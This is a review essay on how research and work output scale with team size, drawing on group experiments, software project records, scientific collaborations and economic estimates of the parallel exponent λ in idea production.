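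In *The cost of coordination can exceed the benefit of collaboration in performing* (2023), researchers trained people individually and then had them work in pairs. The pairs improved with practice, but in most situations they did no better than individuals. Switching from solo work to pairs reduced speed and efficiency by more than a partner added, even when the partner was an expert. However, a second well-trained expert improved accuracy on the most complicated tasks.

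### Teams of up to 32

In *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task* (2016), Mao, Mason and colleagues tested much larger teams on crisis mapping, a job that volunteers do after real disasters. They read social media posts, pick out reports of damage and place them on a map for relief agencies. Much of the work divides easily because different people can read different posts, but someone has to notice when several posts describe the same washed-out bridge.

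The researchers recruited workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs, and assigned them at random to teams of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. 258 people in 47 teams completed the experiment. Every team had an hour to work through the same 1,567 tweets about Typhoon Pablo, which struck the Philippines in December 2012. Members could see each other's entries and talk in chat rooms, but nobody told them how to organize themselves. Their pay rose with their own active time and with the team's performance.

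To score the maps, the researchers checked every event that any team had reported and verified 49 distinct events. A team's score is the harmonic mean of its precision, the share of its reports that were correct, and its recall, the share of the 49 events that it found. The harmonic mean is low if either is low. A team that reports 40 events, 20 of them correct, has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 0.41 and a score of 0.45.

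Scores rose with the amount of labor over the whole range. Many members of the larger teams complained that there were too many people to coordinate and that smaller teams would have done better, but the smaller teams scored worse. If adding people eventually slows this job down, as Brooks would predict, it does so only in teams of more than 32.

Output per person seemed to decline with team size, although the bend in the curve was not statistically significant. Even a perfectly coordinated team would show some decline, because there were only 49 events to find and teams probably found the obvious ones first, leaving harder ones for additional members. The size of the problem was fixed, and output per person might have held steady if the supply of tweets had grown with the team.

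Members of the largest teams also put in about 30% less effort each than people who worked alone. The researchers estimated effort by counting each person's actions, weighted by how long each kind usually takes. People in large teams spent roughly half as much time classifying events, which takes thought, and more time filtering out irrelevant tweets, which can be as easy as clicking a delete button repeatedly. They did this even though their pay depended on their own activity and they knew the researchers were monitoring it.

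A loss of 30% per person still leaves a team of 32 with the effort of about 22 people working alone. To compare real teams with people who didn't communicate, Mao and colleagues built synthetic teams by pooling the reports of randomly chosen people from the 18 who had worked alone. Small synthetic teams generally did better than small real ones. The synthetic teams' scores peaked at around eight person-hours and then declined, because each extra person added wrong reports as well as right ones, and nobody reconciled them. Real teams of 16 or 32 scored 0.535 on average, compared with 0.348 for synthetic teams of 16 to 18.

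This is the most encouraging experimental result on scaling, but the baseline was weak because nobody edited the synthetic teams' pooled reports. An organizer could have raised their score considerably by spending an hour merging duplicates and deleting reports that only one person had made. The synthetic teams also drew on only 18 people, so any two teams of 16 shared at least 14 members. There were only eight real teams of 16 or 32. The experiment shows that large teams can remove errors and duplicates without anyone designing a procedure for it, but it didn't test whether 16 people talking to each other do better than 15 working alone and one editor.

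The largest teams also did about as well as the volunteers who had mapped the typhoon in 2012. Between 18 and 32 volunteers had worked for twelve hours, or 216 to 384 person-hours if everyone worked throughout, while a team of 32 beginners in the experiment worked at most 32 person-hours. However, the comparison is biased against the volunteers, because the researchers' list of correct events included only those that at least one experimental team had reported. An event that only the volunteers had found therefore counted against them. The volunteers also used different tools, which may explain part of the difference in productivity. If so, a better shared map can matter more than a large change in the number of people.

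### Pairs at Procter & Gamble

Experienced professionals working on their own company's problems resemble a research laboratory more closely than strangers recruited online do. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) studied 776 such professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, in one-day online workshops in 2024. They randomly assigned each person to develop a product idea alone or in a pair. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side, which is how the company normally starts new products. Some individuals and pairs used an AI tool, but this section compares only the individuals and pairs who worked without it.

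Experts scored the quality of each proposal from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it. Without AI, pairs scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than individuals. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average pair's proposal was better than about 59% of the individuals' proposals. Pairs and individuals spent a similar amount of time on the task, so pairs used about twice as much labor.

Instead of pairing two people, the company could have had each write a proposal alone and kept the better one. With a perfect judge choosing, the expected gain is 0.56 standard deviations, more than twice what the pairs achieved. That figure is somewhat too high, because part of the spread in scores comes from disagreement among the experts rather than differences in quality. But even if disagreement made up half of the variance, the gain would still be 0.40 standard deviations. Dell'Acqua and colleagues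 didn't run this comparison, and real managers are not perfect judges, but pairs that outperform one person may not outperform two people working separately.

One reason for the modest gain may be that many pairs didn't combine their knowledge. Their proposals tended to be either mainly technical or mainly commercial, which Dell'Acqua and colleagues think reflects the view of the more influential member. The pairs also didn't have to find a time to meet, as they normally would, because the workshop's organizers had set one. Executives had told the researchers that finding a time when both departments could meet was an obstacle.

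### Kasparov against the World

In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against a team called the World. As Yudkowsky tells it, more than fifty thousand people took part at least once. Four young chess stars coordinated the team, and a fifth master advised it. Participants discussed the position in online forums and then voted, and the team played the move with the most votes. About five thousand people voted on a typical move. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, at about two days for each pair of moves. He said he had never put so much effort into anything in his life, and in a book about the match he called it "the greatest game in the history of chess".

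Yudkowsky concluded that the World had gained from its size, because he judged that it played far better than its strongest members could have individually. He also concluded that about 10¹⁸ synapses (the connections between neurons) in the voters' brains had still lost to the 10¹⁴ in Kasparov's. He acknowledged that this comparison was unfair because many voters were too weak to contribute much to the analysis, but thought that this kind of unfairness might be typical of how civilization scales. Humans can't copy skills between brains, and the voters could share their understanding only by describing it in words.

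In a later correction, Yudkowsky wrote that Kasparov had apparently been reading the World's forums during the game, while the World could not see Kasparov's thinking. Yudkowsky thought this substantially weakened the evidence. Kasparov could anticipate the World's plans and use its analysis.

Another problem is that the voting system gives the same weight to someone who has studied a position for two days as to someone who has glanced at it. Suppose that a thousand of five thousand voters have studied the position and all choose the best move, while the other four thousand choose between that move and a tempting mistake. If 60% of the casual voters choose the mistake, the best move wins by 2,600 votes to 2,400. If 65% of them do, it loses by the same margin. Advice from the coordinators could change many of those votes, but then the team's strength would depend more on a few advisers than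 on the thousands who followed them. Because the team votes on each move separately, it can also start one plan and then switch to another, when either would have been good if the team had stuck to it.

Chess analysis is also hard to divide among people. Someone who joins a team of five thousand will probably spend most of their time on moves that others have already examined. Even if five thousand people divided every line of play perfectly, they would see only two or three moves further than one person, counting each side's moves separately, because a typical position has about thirty legal moves and 30^2.5 is about 5,000. Strong players consider only a few moves in each position. If they consider three, five thousand people could see almost eight moves further. But they would have to agree on which three, and what someone finds in one line often changes which other lines are worth studying.

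The defeat is also weak evidence about the parallel exponent, because Kasparov was not a typical member of the World. The World should instead be compared with an ordinary voter who had five thousand times as long to think about each move. If that voter would also have lost to Kasparov, the World could have lost even with perfect coordination. The game shows that many weaker players can fail to replace one much stronger player, partly because of the difference in talent.

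Kasparov's match against the World was also a single game, which the stronger side could have lost by chance. If the World would have scored 64% against him over many games, counting a draw as half a win, and half of the games were drawn, it would still lose 11% of them. A better experiment would have teams of two, three and four players with known ratings play many games against individuals and against each other. Researchers could then rate each team and see how much stronger it was than its members, and how much extra thinking time would give a single player the same improvement.

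### Short experiments and small groups

Apart from the chess game, the largest groups in these studies had 32 people, who worked together for an hour. Mao and colleagues had expected more benefit from the division of labor and suspected that an hour was too short for people to develop one, especially if they were beginners. The organization whose volunteers mapped the real typhoon started as a single team in which everyone did everything. Over time it split into specialist teams for monitoring the media, locating events and verifying reports. The gains from specialization that Becker and Murphy describe come from this kind of learning, so experiments that end before people have specialized will make large groups look worse than they are.

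The time it takes to get started has the same effect. A team that takes twenty minutes to work out who does what loses a third of an hour-long experiment, but almost nothing from a project that takes each member 2,000 hours.

But short experiments also leave out many of the problems of real projects. Participants don't leave halfway through a year and have to train a successor, discover in the eighth month that two halves of a design don't fit together, or wait weeks for another department's results. They usually receive an already defined task with clear instructions and a known deadline, whereas much of the difficulty in research is deciding what to work on. We can't tell from the experiments whether leaving out these problems matters more than leaving out the gains from specialization.

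Experiments with small groups also estimate the exponent λ too imprecisely to extrapolate to large groups. With eight people, a λ of 0.75 gives only 23% more output than a λ of 0.65, and an experiment with a few dozen groups could easily miss that difference. The same difference in λ gives four times the output with a million people. Ingham's rope-pulling results suggest that λ may not stay constant even between two and six people.

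## Records of software projects and scientific teams

Some software projects and scientific collaborations involve hundreds or thousands of people and last for years, making them far larger and longer than any laboratory experiment on groups. Version-control systems record who changed each line of a program and when, and journals list who wrote each paper. But nobody assigned people to these teams at random, so a difference between small and large teams may come from the work they took on rather than their size.

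### Brooks's law

Brooks based his argument about man-months on his time managing OS/360, the operating system for IBM's System/360 computers. More than a thousand people worked on it at the peak, and it took about 5,000 person-years between 1963 and 1966. It was late, needed more memory than planned and cost several times the estimate. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, he summarized this experience as Brooks's law, "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", which he called an outrageous oversimplification.

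Brooks's law applies only to people who join a project late. Brooks thought that even a far more efficient small team would have been too slow to replace the large one that built OS/360. He imagined ten programmers, each seven times as productive as the people on OS/360, who gained another factor of seven from having so few colleagues to talk to. They would do 490 person-years of work a year and still need about ten years, by which time customers might no longer want the product.

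One manager's memory of OS/360, a single late project, isn't enough to measure how large the loss was, because nobody built the system again with fewer people for comparison.

### The COCOMO exponent

Barry Boehm tried to measure the loss across many projects. His Constructive Cost Model, or COCOMO, which he published in 1981 and based on 63 projects, predicts the effort that a program takes from its length:

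effort in person-months = A × (thousands of lines of code)^B.

If B were 1, a program ten times as long would take ten times the effort. Boehm's values for B ranged from 1.05, for small teams doing familiar work, to 1.20, for programs under tight constraints such as aircraft control software. With B = 1.20, a program ten times as long takes 10^1.2, or about 15.8, times the effort, so each person-month yields 37% less code. With B = 1.05, it takes 11.2 times the effort, and each person-month yields 11% less.

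B relates effort to the length of the program, and a second equation in the model lets us convert it into the parallel exponent λ. For tightly constrained programs, a project's duration grows as its effort to the power 0.32. A program of 10,000 lines then takes 8.4 months with an average of 5.3 people, while one of 100,000 lines takes 20.4 months with an average of 34.5 people. The larger team has 6.5 times as many people and writes code 4.1 times as fast, which gives a λ of about 0.75. For familiar work, the same calculation gives 0.92.

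Both figures describe growing-problem scaling, because the program grows with the team. Speeding up work on the same program is less efficient. In the 1981 model, finishing a project in three quarters of its normal time takes 23% more effort. The team must therefore be 1.23/0.75 = 1.64 times as large to go 1.33 times as fast, which gives a λ of about 0.58. Boehm thought hardly any project could go faster than that, however many people it hired.

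In the later COCOMO II, B depends partly on how well people organize the project. A presentation to the PSM Users' Group (1998) gives B as 1.01 plus the sum of five scale factors, which have much more influence on big projects than on small ones. According to the University of Southern California (USC) manual, these factors cover how familiar the product is, how flexible its requirements are, how thoroughly the team has dealt with design risks, how well its members work together and how mature their process is. If all five were ideal, B would be 1.01, and a program ten times as long would take only 10.2 times the effort.

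Other industry data show no consistent loss from scale. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Gut and Goldman, 2024), in its review of earlier work, describes an analysis of a large collection of company projects by Lavazza and colleagues, who mostly found no statistically clear gain or loss from scale. Projects in the programming language Java became more efficient with size, while those in the older language PL/I became less efficient.

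### The dispute over open-source projects

Open-source projects publish their code and let outsiders propose changes. They record each change as a commit, a saved set of edits with an author and a time, so researchers can see how many people worked on a project in a given week and how much they changed. Two groups at ETH Zurich studied such records from GitHub, a website that hosts code, and got opposite results.

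*How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum* (Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi, 2014) studied 164 software projects with 5 to 1,678 contributors. For each five-day window in a project's history, it compared the number of commits with the number of people who made them. On average, commits grew as the number of active developers to the power 4/3, so twice as many developers made about 2.5 times as many commits. For the Apache web server, the exponent was about 1.5.

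Sornette and colleagues proposed two explanations. One commit can trigger others, as when a developer notices a bug in a colleague's new code and fixes it. A larger group is also more likely to include one of the rare people who do an enormous amount of work. This second effect requires no teamwork. If the share of developers who make more than r commits falls as 1/r^μ, with μ below 1, total output grows as the number of developers to the power 1/μ. They measured a μ of 0.92 for Apache, which gives an exponent of only 1.09, so prolific individuals don't fully explain Apache's exponent of 1.5.

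Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2016), in *From Aristotle to Ringelmann*, found that output grew more slowly than team size in 58 popular software projects with more than 50 contributors each. They measured output by the number of characters that developers inserted, deleted or replaced in a week, because a commit can be anything from a typo correction to a whole new component. They counted everyone who had committed in the previous 295 days as a team member, since a developer who went longer without committing had less than a 10% chance of returning. Weekly output per member scaled as team size to the power −0.86, or −0.75 when they measured output in commits. Total commits therefore grew as team size to the power 0.25, so a team ten times as large made about 1.8 times as many commits.

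Most of this loss came from members who committed nothing in a given week. Among those who did commit, commits per person fell only as team size to the power −0.24, so the number of active people must have grown roughly as the square root of team size. A team of 500 would have about three times as many active people in a week as a team of 50, and each would make about 58% as many commits. Coordination costs could explain why active people do less, but they are a poorer explanation for the absence of volunteers who sent in one correction months earlier.

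Maillart and Sornette (2016), in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, replied that the two research groups had studied different kinds of project. Of their 164 projects, 134 had fewer than 50 contributors. They concluded that their result holds for up to 30 to 50 people working at once, and that the opposite result may hold for larger projects. They also objected that the 295-day definition ignored one-time contributors, who they said made 40% of all contributions. That figure can't be right if contributions means commits. By their count, 30,845 people made 581,353 commits in those projects, so people who committed only once made at most about 5% of the commits.

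Gut and Goldman applied each group's method to both sets of projects to test whether the choice of projects explained the disagreement. The table gives the number of projects in which output grew faster than team size.

| Method | Projects of Sornette and colleagues | Projects of Scholtes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sornette and colleagues | 147 of 148 | 55 of 58 |
| The same, without a statistical filter | 134 of 148 | 42 of 58 |
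| Scholtes and colleagues | 29 of 159 | 0 of 58 |
| The same, without the first 330 days | 65 of 150 | 11 of 57 |

The answer depended much more on the method than on the projects. Gut and Goldman found a distortion in each method. Sornette and colleagues averaged only the exponents that differed from zero at p < 0.01. An exponent near zero means that output hardly rises when more people are active, so this filter tended to remove the periods that were the strongest evidence against their conclusion. Scholtes and colleagues included each project's first days on GitHub, when developers often upload code written before the project went public. These uploads look like a burst of output from a tiny team. With both distortions removed, 85% of all the projects still gain from size under one method, compared with 37% under the other.

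The two groups also measured output differently, but this probably matters less. Gut and Goldman found that Sornette and colleagues had actually counted changed files instead of commits. In the 58 projects, commits per active developer also fell as team size grew, though less steeply than edited characters did.

Some of the remaining gap may come from how each group counted people, a question Gut and Goldman left for future work. Suppose twenty developers work independently and commit at random. Each averages half a commit per five-day window in a quiet period and two in a busy period. A typical quiet window has 10 commits from 8 active people, and a typical busy one has 40 commits from 17. Commits quadruple while the number of active people only slightly more than doubles, which gives an exponent of about 1.8, even though the team hasn't changed and nobody has helped anyone else. Five-day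 windows can therefore produce faster-than-proportional growth because people who commit more often are more likely to be counted in a given window.

The 295-day count has the opposite bias. Suppose five core developers make ten commits a week each, and 45 other people make one commit each over 42 weeks. The team has grown from 5 to 50, but weekly commits have risen only from 50 to 51. Output per member has fallen by 90%, although the core developers are as productive as before. Scholtes and colleagues still found a decline when they left out people who had committed only once, but people who commit twice distort the count almost as much.

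Gut and Goldman describe effective team size, a measure by Murić and colleagues that accounts for unequal contributions. It equals the headcount if everyone does the same amount of work and approaches 1 if one person does nearly everything. For example, a project with eleven developers, where one does 90% of the work and the others do 1% each, has an effective team size of about 1.7. In projects with fewer than 20 contributors, Murić and colleagues found higher productivity where a few developers did most of the work.

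### A larger sample of projects

Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer later worked with Christoph Gote on a sample better balanced by project size (Gote et al., 2022, *Big Data = Big Insights?*). A random sample of GitHub projects contains almost no large ones, because after basic filtering about 96,000 have two to four members and only 28 have more than 871. The team therefore sampled from ten size classes and obtained 201 projects with 2 to 1,711 members. They measured output over 42-week periods in eight ways, including commits, lines of code and program complexity.

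Larger teams produced less per member on all eight measures. The fitted curves imply that doubling a team reduces output per member by 13% to 21%. After Gote and colleagues controlled for how developers edited each other's code, the reduction was 22% to 30%. The first range is probably the better guide to what happens when a team doubles, because the second leaves out a benefit that tends to come with growth. In this sample, people who edited the code of more colleagues were more productive, and larger teams had more such editing.

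A loss of 13% to 21% per doubling corresponds to a λ between 0.66 and 0.80, close to the 0.75 from COCOMO's tightly constrained programs. But team size alone explained less than 15% of the variation in output per member, and among small teams, output per member differed by a factor of about 10,000.

Some of the loss probably comes from coordination. In the 58 projects that Scholtes and colleagues studied, output per person fell fastest where developers increasingly had to build on each other's changes. *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (2019) treats this as evidence of growing coordination overhead.

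Even in the most pessimistic of these estimates, a doubled team changes 10% more characters a week. Total output would have to fall for extra people to make a project later, so these results do not confirm Brooks's law, although researchers often present them that way. A project could still lose a month while it trains newcomers, and an average over 42 weeks would not show it.

### Team size in science

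*The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge* (Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi, 2007) shows that scientists increasingly work in teams, and that papers by teams typically get more citations than papers by single authors. This suggests that scientists see advantages in collaborating, but it doesn't show that they divide work efficiently. Suppose a paper by five authors gets twice as many citations as a paper by one, and takes each of the five as long as writing a paper alone. If each could have written a paper alone, their five papers would have received two and a half times as many citations in total as the joint paper.

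Citation counts also don't distinguish a paper that opens up a subject from one that refines it. Wu, Wang and Evans tried to separate the two in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), which *Nature* published in revised form in 2019. They used the disruption index,

D = (i − j) / (i + j + k),

where i is the number of later papers that cite a given paper but none of its references, j is the number that cite both, and k is the number that cite only its references. A paper that replaces earlier work scores close to 1, because later authors stop citing what came before it. A paper that builds on earlier work has a low or negative score, because later authors cite it together with its sources.

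*Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019) describes a study whose published version covered 65 million papers, patents and pieces of software. Teams of up to three people more often introduced new ideas and drew on older, less popular work, while large teams more often developed recent, prominent ideas.

Critics argue that this result may come from the lengths of reference lists. Suppose 100 later papers cite a paper, and each has a 2% chance of also citing any given item on its reference list. If the list has 10 items, about 18 of the 100 papers cite at least one of them, so i − j is 64. If the list has 50 items, about 64 of the papers do, and i − j is −28. The longer list alone makes the paper look less disruptive, so if large teams write longer lists, their papers will seem less disruptive too.

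*The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) tested this with articles in the journal *PNAS*. The journal published some articles in its usual format and others in a long format that differed mainly in having more references. The study also analyzed 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015. The overall effect of team size was no larger than noise, and with suitable controls, disruption rose with team size.

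Whether to control for the number of references depends on why large teams cite more. If journals have allowed longer reference lists over the years while teams happened to grow, researchers should control for list length. If large teams cite more because they build on more earlier work, controlling for it would hide part of the difference researchers are trying to measure. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) describes this dilemma and finds some evidence that large teams cite more because they build on more earlier work.

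The dispute continued in 2026. *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (2026) concludes that the advantage of small teams is largely an artifact of measurement. In *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) respond that an alternative index used by critics wrongly classifies developmental papers as disruptive. They find that larger teams are still more likely to produce strongly developmental work after controlling for the length of reference lists.

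We couldn't infer from either result how efficiently groups scale, because the index measures the kind of contribution a paper makes, not how much labor it took. Even if small teams are more disruptive, three thousand people in a field can form a thousand teams of three. The field's size would prevent disruptive work only if something else, such as funding or equipment, forced people into large teams.

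### Open collaborations in mathematics

In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers used his blog to start the first Polymath project, an attempt to find an elementary proof of a special case of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, a result in combinatorics that can be interpreted in terms of multidimensional tic-tac-toe. According to *Toward a Comparative Cognitive History* (2012), anyone in the world could join, and the rules discouraged people from working extensively on their own without discussing their progress. *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (2013) explains that the guidelines aimed for a rapid exchange of informal ideas and did not ask people to split the problem into parallel tasks.

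Few people contributed despite the open invitation. Gowers and Nielsen (2009), in *Massively collaborative mathematics*, counted 27 people who wrote about 800 substantive comments over 37 days, an average of about 30 each. The average is a poor guide to who did the work, since one comment may contain the decisive idea. Maillart and Sornette note that a few contributors do most of the work in open collaborations generally.

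Keeping up with other people's contributions can take a lot of time. In the third "mini-Polymath", a later event that also had 27 participants, the group solved a problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad in 74 minutes with 174 comments, an average of one every 26 seconds. Someone who needed 30 seconds to understand each comment would have needed 87 minutes to read them all, longer than the whole event. If twice as many people had each commented at the same rate, everyone would have had twice as much to read. The group's total reading would then have quadrupled, roughly as the number of pairs does in Brooks's count.

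Fifteen more Polymath projects followed the first, and *A collaborative path to scientific discovery* (2021) reports that six of them led to a peer-reviewed publication. Several others started well and then stalled. *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (2014) explains that their first ideas ran into obstacles and that participants' attention then fell below a critical mass. We can't tell whether six out of fifteen is a low success rate without knowing how often ordinary collaborations succeed on problems of similar difficulty.

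Mathematicians can collaborate on a larger scale when the work splits into questions that people can answer separately. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) describes a collaboration of more than fifty people on the relations between 4,694 simple algebraic laws. They asked whether each law implies each of the others, which gives about 22 million questions (4,694 × 4,693). Contributors had diverse backgrounds and couldn't rely on the usual trust between coauthors, so they used Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. They still had to track progress and combine discussions from several forums into one coherent account.

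### Thousands of physicists

Some scientific work requires far more people than any of these mathematical projects. ATLAS and CMS, two collaborations at the European particle physics laboratory CERN, each run their own detector at the Large Hadron Collider. Their joint 2015 paper measuring the mass of the Higgs boson, a particle they had discovered three years earlier, had more than 5,000 authors. Five people couldn't have done the same work by taking a thousand times as long, because it included designing magnets and electronics, writing software, and operating the detectors around the clock while the collider ran.

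Most of the 5,000 authors did not work on that measurement, because the collaborations also credit people who built and ran the detectors. We therefore can't tell from the size of the author list how many people analyzed the data.

The work on the two detectors also partly overlaps. Combining two independent, equally precise measurements reduces the random error by only 29%, a small gain for twice the people and equipment. Duplication usually wastes effort in research, but physicists also wanted a second group to confirm the discovery with a different instrument, and the second result made the first more credible.

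### Large teams form around large problems

The main weakness of all these records is that people choose the size of a team to suit the work. Suppose one research problem takes 2 person-years and another takes 100, and each leads to one paper. If one person solves the first in two years and twenty people solve the second in five, the large team produces a fiftieth as many papers per person-year, even if its members lose no time to coordination. Comparing the two teams by their papers would make large teams look extremely inefficient.

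The bias can also go the other way, because a promising open-source project attracts volunteers. Its large team may then be a result of its productivity instead of a cause. Following one project over time doesn't fully solve the problem, because a project changes as it grows. Later developers have to avoid breaking what thousands of users depend on, a constraint the early developers didn't have. Output per person could therefore fall because the program got older, even if team size had no effect.

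The estimates of λ are therefore less reliable than their agreement suggests. COCOMO's 0.75 and the range of 0.66 to 0.80 from Gote and colleagues describe how output varies across projects that happened to have teams of different sizes. The exponent for adding people to the same work could be higher or lower. The claim that open-source developers become more productive in larger teams is weaker still, because it depends on how researchers count the team. Even Sornette and colleagues found that the effect was mostly limited to small projects.

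Other findings don't rely on comparing teams that do different work. A few people can do most of the work on a project, so its headcount can greatly overstate the labor that went into it. The detectors at CERN show that thousands of specialists can complete a project that no small team could, but not how much of their time went into coordination.

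## Evidence from research fields and whole economies

A research field can grow without enlarging any of its teams. If a thousand teams of three become two thousand, communication inside each team takes no longer than before, but more teams pursue the same results and the easiest problems run out sooner. To study these losses, economists compare the research effort of whole industries and countries with the progress that followed. Their data cover far more people and years than any project record, but they can't measure the parallel exponent λ directly from such data and have to infer it from an equation.

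### The idea production function

In the form that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses, the idea production function is

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β),

where S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. Economists usually measure A by total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from given amounts of labor and capital.

The exponent λ measures crowding at a single moment, which economists call "stepping on toes". If research effort doubled overnight, technology would at first grow 2^λ times as fast. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances, which economists call "fishing out". With β = 2.4, the same researchers would produce less than a fifth as much growth once technology had doubled.

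Growth is steady only if the right-hand side of the equation stays constant. If research effort grows at a rate g_S and technology at a rate g, then S^λ grows at λ·g_S while A^(−β) shrinks at β·g. These cancel when λ·g_S = β·g, so

g = λ·g_S / β.

The essay uses λ = 0.75, β = 2.4 and 4% annual growth in research effort, so technology grows by 0.75 × 4% / 2.4 = 1.25% a year. Over forty years, research effort grows about fivefold, which would make progress 3.3 times as fast if ideas stayed equally hard to find. But technology also advances by about 65%, which makes each further percent of improvement 3.3 times as hard, so growth stays at 1.25%.

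Many other pairs of values give the same 1.25%. The table shows what would happen under four of them if research effort suddenly doubled and then kept growing at 4% a year.

| λ | β | Immediate rise in the growth rate | Extra technology after 20 years | Extra technology in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 100% | 15% | 24% |
| 0.75 | 2.4 | 68% | 12% | 24% |
| 0.375 | 1.2 | 30% | 6% | 24% |
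| 0.2 | 0.64 | 15% | 3% | 24% |

The long-run gain is the same in every row because it depends only on the ratio λ/β. To tell the rows apart, an economist would need a sudden change in research effort and an accurate record of the following years. Even after an overnight doubling, growth over the next twenty years would differ by only about 0.4 percentage points a year between λ = 0.75 and λ = 0.2. Recessions and changes in data quality could easily hide that difference. Actual research effort has mostly grown gradually, which makes the two exponents even harder to separate.

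### Moore's law

Bloom, Jones and colleagues made the best-known measurements of this kind in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Their clearest example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. They found that this doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

In the 2017 working-paper version, Bloom and colleagues divided the total research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers by the average wage of highly skilled workers to estimate how many researchers the money could have hired. Chip density grew by a steady 35% a year from 1971 to 2014 while the number of researchers rose, so growth per researcher fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year. The industry-wide factor ranged from 8 to 26, depending on which spending they counted.

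An 18-fold increase in researchers with no increase in speed could result from poor parallel efficiency, from chip design becoming harder, or from both. If ideas had stayed equally hard to find, λ would have to be zero, meaning the extra researchers contributed nothing. But if λ is 1, a β of only 0.2 explains the same history, because chips improved so much that even slowly growing difficulty added up. A λ of 0.5 with a β of 0.1 fits equally well. We therefore can't infer the effect of crowding from the factor of 18 unless we already know how much harder chip design became.

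Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity, or growth per unit of research effort, fell almost everywhere they looked. Across the American economy, it fell by a factor of 41 between the 1930s and the 2000s, while research effort rose by a factor of 23. It also fell in more than 85% of the firms in their sample. There were exceptions, such as cotton research, where one of two measures showed productivity rising. According to the blog Nintil, a follow-up applied the method outside the United States and reached a similar result.

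For most of their calculations, Bloom and colleagues assumed that λ is 1. They gave several reasons, including that economists don't agree on a value and that a lower λ would change the size of the decline but not its direction. When they repeated the calculations with λ = 0.75 in an appendix, research productivity in the whole economy halved every 17 years instead of every 13.

The λ of 0.75 in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* comes from this robustness check. The essay also cites some evidence from Jones and Williams that λ is above 0.5. So 0.75 may be a reasonable guess, but Bloom and colleagues didn't estimate it from data.

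They also suggested that λ may be lower in the short run than in the long run. Doubling research within a year would cause a lot of duplication and use up the available talent, while a gradual increase gives newcomers time to train and find different problems. An exponent estimated from decades of slow growth could therefore be too high for a sudden expansion.

### Direct estimates of crowding

Other economists have tried to estimate λ statistically, usually by comparing countries, industries or years with different amounts of research. Neves and Sequeira (2018), in *Spillovers in the production of knowledge*, combined many studies of how much existing knowledge helps researchers produce new knowledge. In a companion analysis of the crowding effect, they found an average λ of about 0.2. At that value, ten times as much research produces 1.6 times as many new ideas, compared with 5.6 times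 at λ = 0.75.

The estimates were higher when economists measured research by labor, and lower when the sample included only rich countries. The estimates also showed some sign of publication bias, meaning that journals may have been more likely to publish certain results.

Estimates also tended to be higher in studies that used instrumental variables, which look only at changes in research effort with an outside cause. One possible explanation is measurement error. If a country's research figures contain random mistakes, some of the variation in them has no effect on output, so an ordinary regression will underestimate the effect of research. Relying on a good outside cause avoids this problem. An average of 0.2 could therefore be too low even if there were no publication bias.

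*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) tabulates earlier estimates of the exponent on research effort, which range from 0.10 to 0.85. Porter and Stern (2000) alone obtained values from 0.20 to 0.85, depending on the statistical model. Most of the other studies used patent counts or small groups of countries, so differences in what they measured explain some of the spread.

λ is hard to estimate because research effort and accumulated knowledge both tend to rise over time. The more a statistical model attributes new ideas to accumulated knowledge, the less it attributes to current researchers, and the lower its estimate of λ. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, surveyed methods for estimating these equations and warned that such difficulties can make the results highly uncertain or unreliable. Better statistical methods can make the uncertainty explicit,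 but they can't make up for the scarcity of sudden changes in research effort, which would help separate the two effects.

### Are ideas really getting harder to find?

If ideas are not getting harder to find, β is close to zero and something else must explain why more research has not produced faster growth. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) summarizes several objections to the claim that research productivity has fallen. Some critics argue that ideas are becoming cheaper to produce, others that the measurements are flawed, and others that technology has become less disruptive but research has not become less efficient. Each of these arguments has its own critics.

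*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) follows the patents of all American firms over 45 years. It measures separately how many patents firms got from their research and how much growth they got from their patents. Patents per unit of research input rose on average. The percentage increase in patents that came with a 1% increase in research stayed flat or rose, so there was no sign that crowding inside firms was getting worse. The link between a firm's patents and its productivity growth was also fairly steady. But firms' growth, after accounting for their patents, declined.

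Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* attributes the slowdown to markets. It argues that researchers still produce valuable innovations at historical rates, but that innovative firms have more trouble gaining market share than they used to. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* argues that adding many artificial researchers is the way to raise growth if Bloom and colleagues are right, but will help much less if markets are the constraint.

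The main weakness of this evidence is that the amount of progress each patent represents can change. If firms now file two patents for an invention that would once have produced one, patents per researcher will double even though nobody has become more inventive. The 2025 Census Bureau version of *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* partly addresses this problem, because it also found little evidence of a decline in high-quality patents that was common to all firms. But measures of patent quality are imperfect, and firm-level data leave out most university research.

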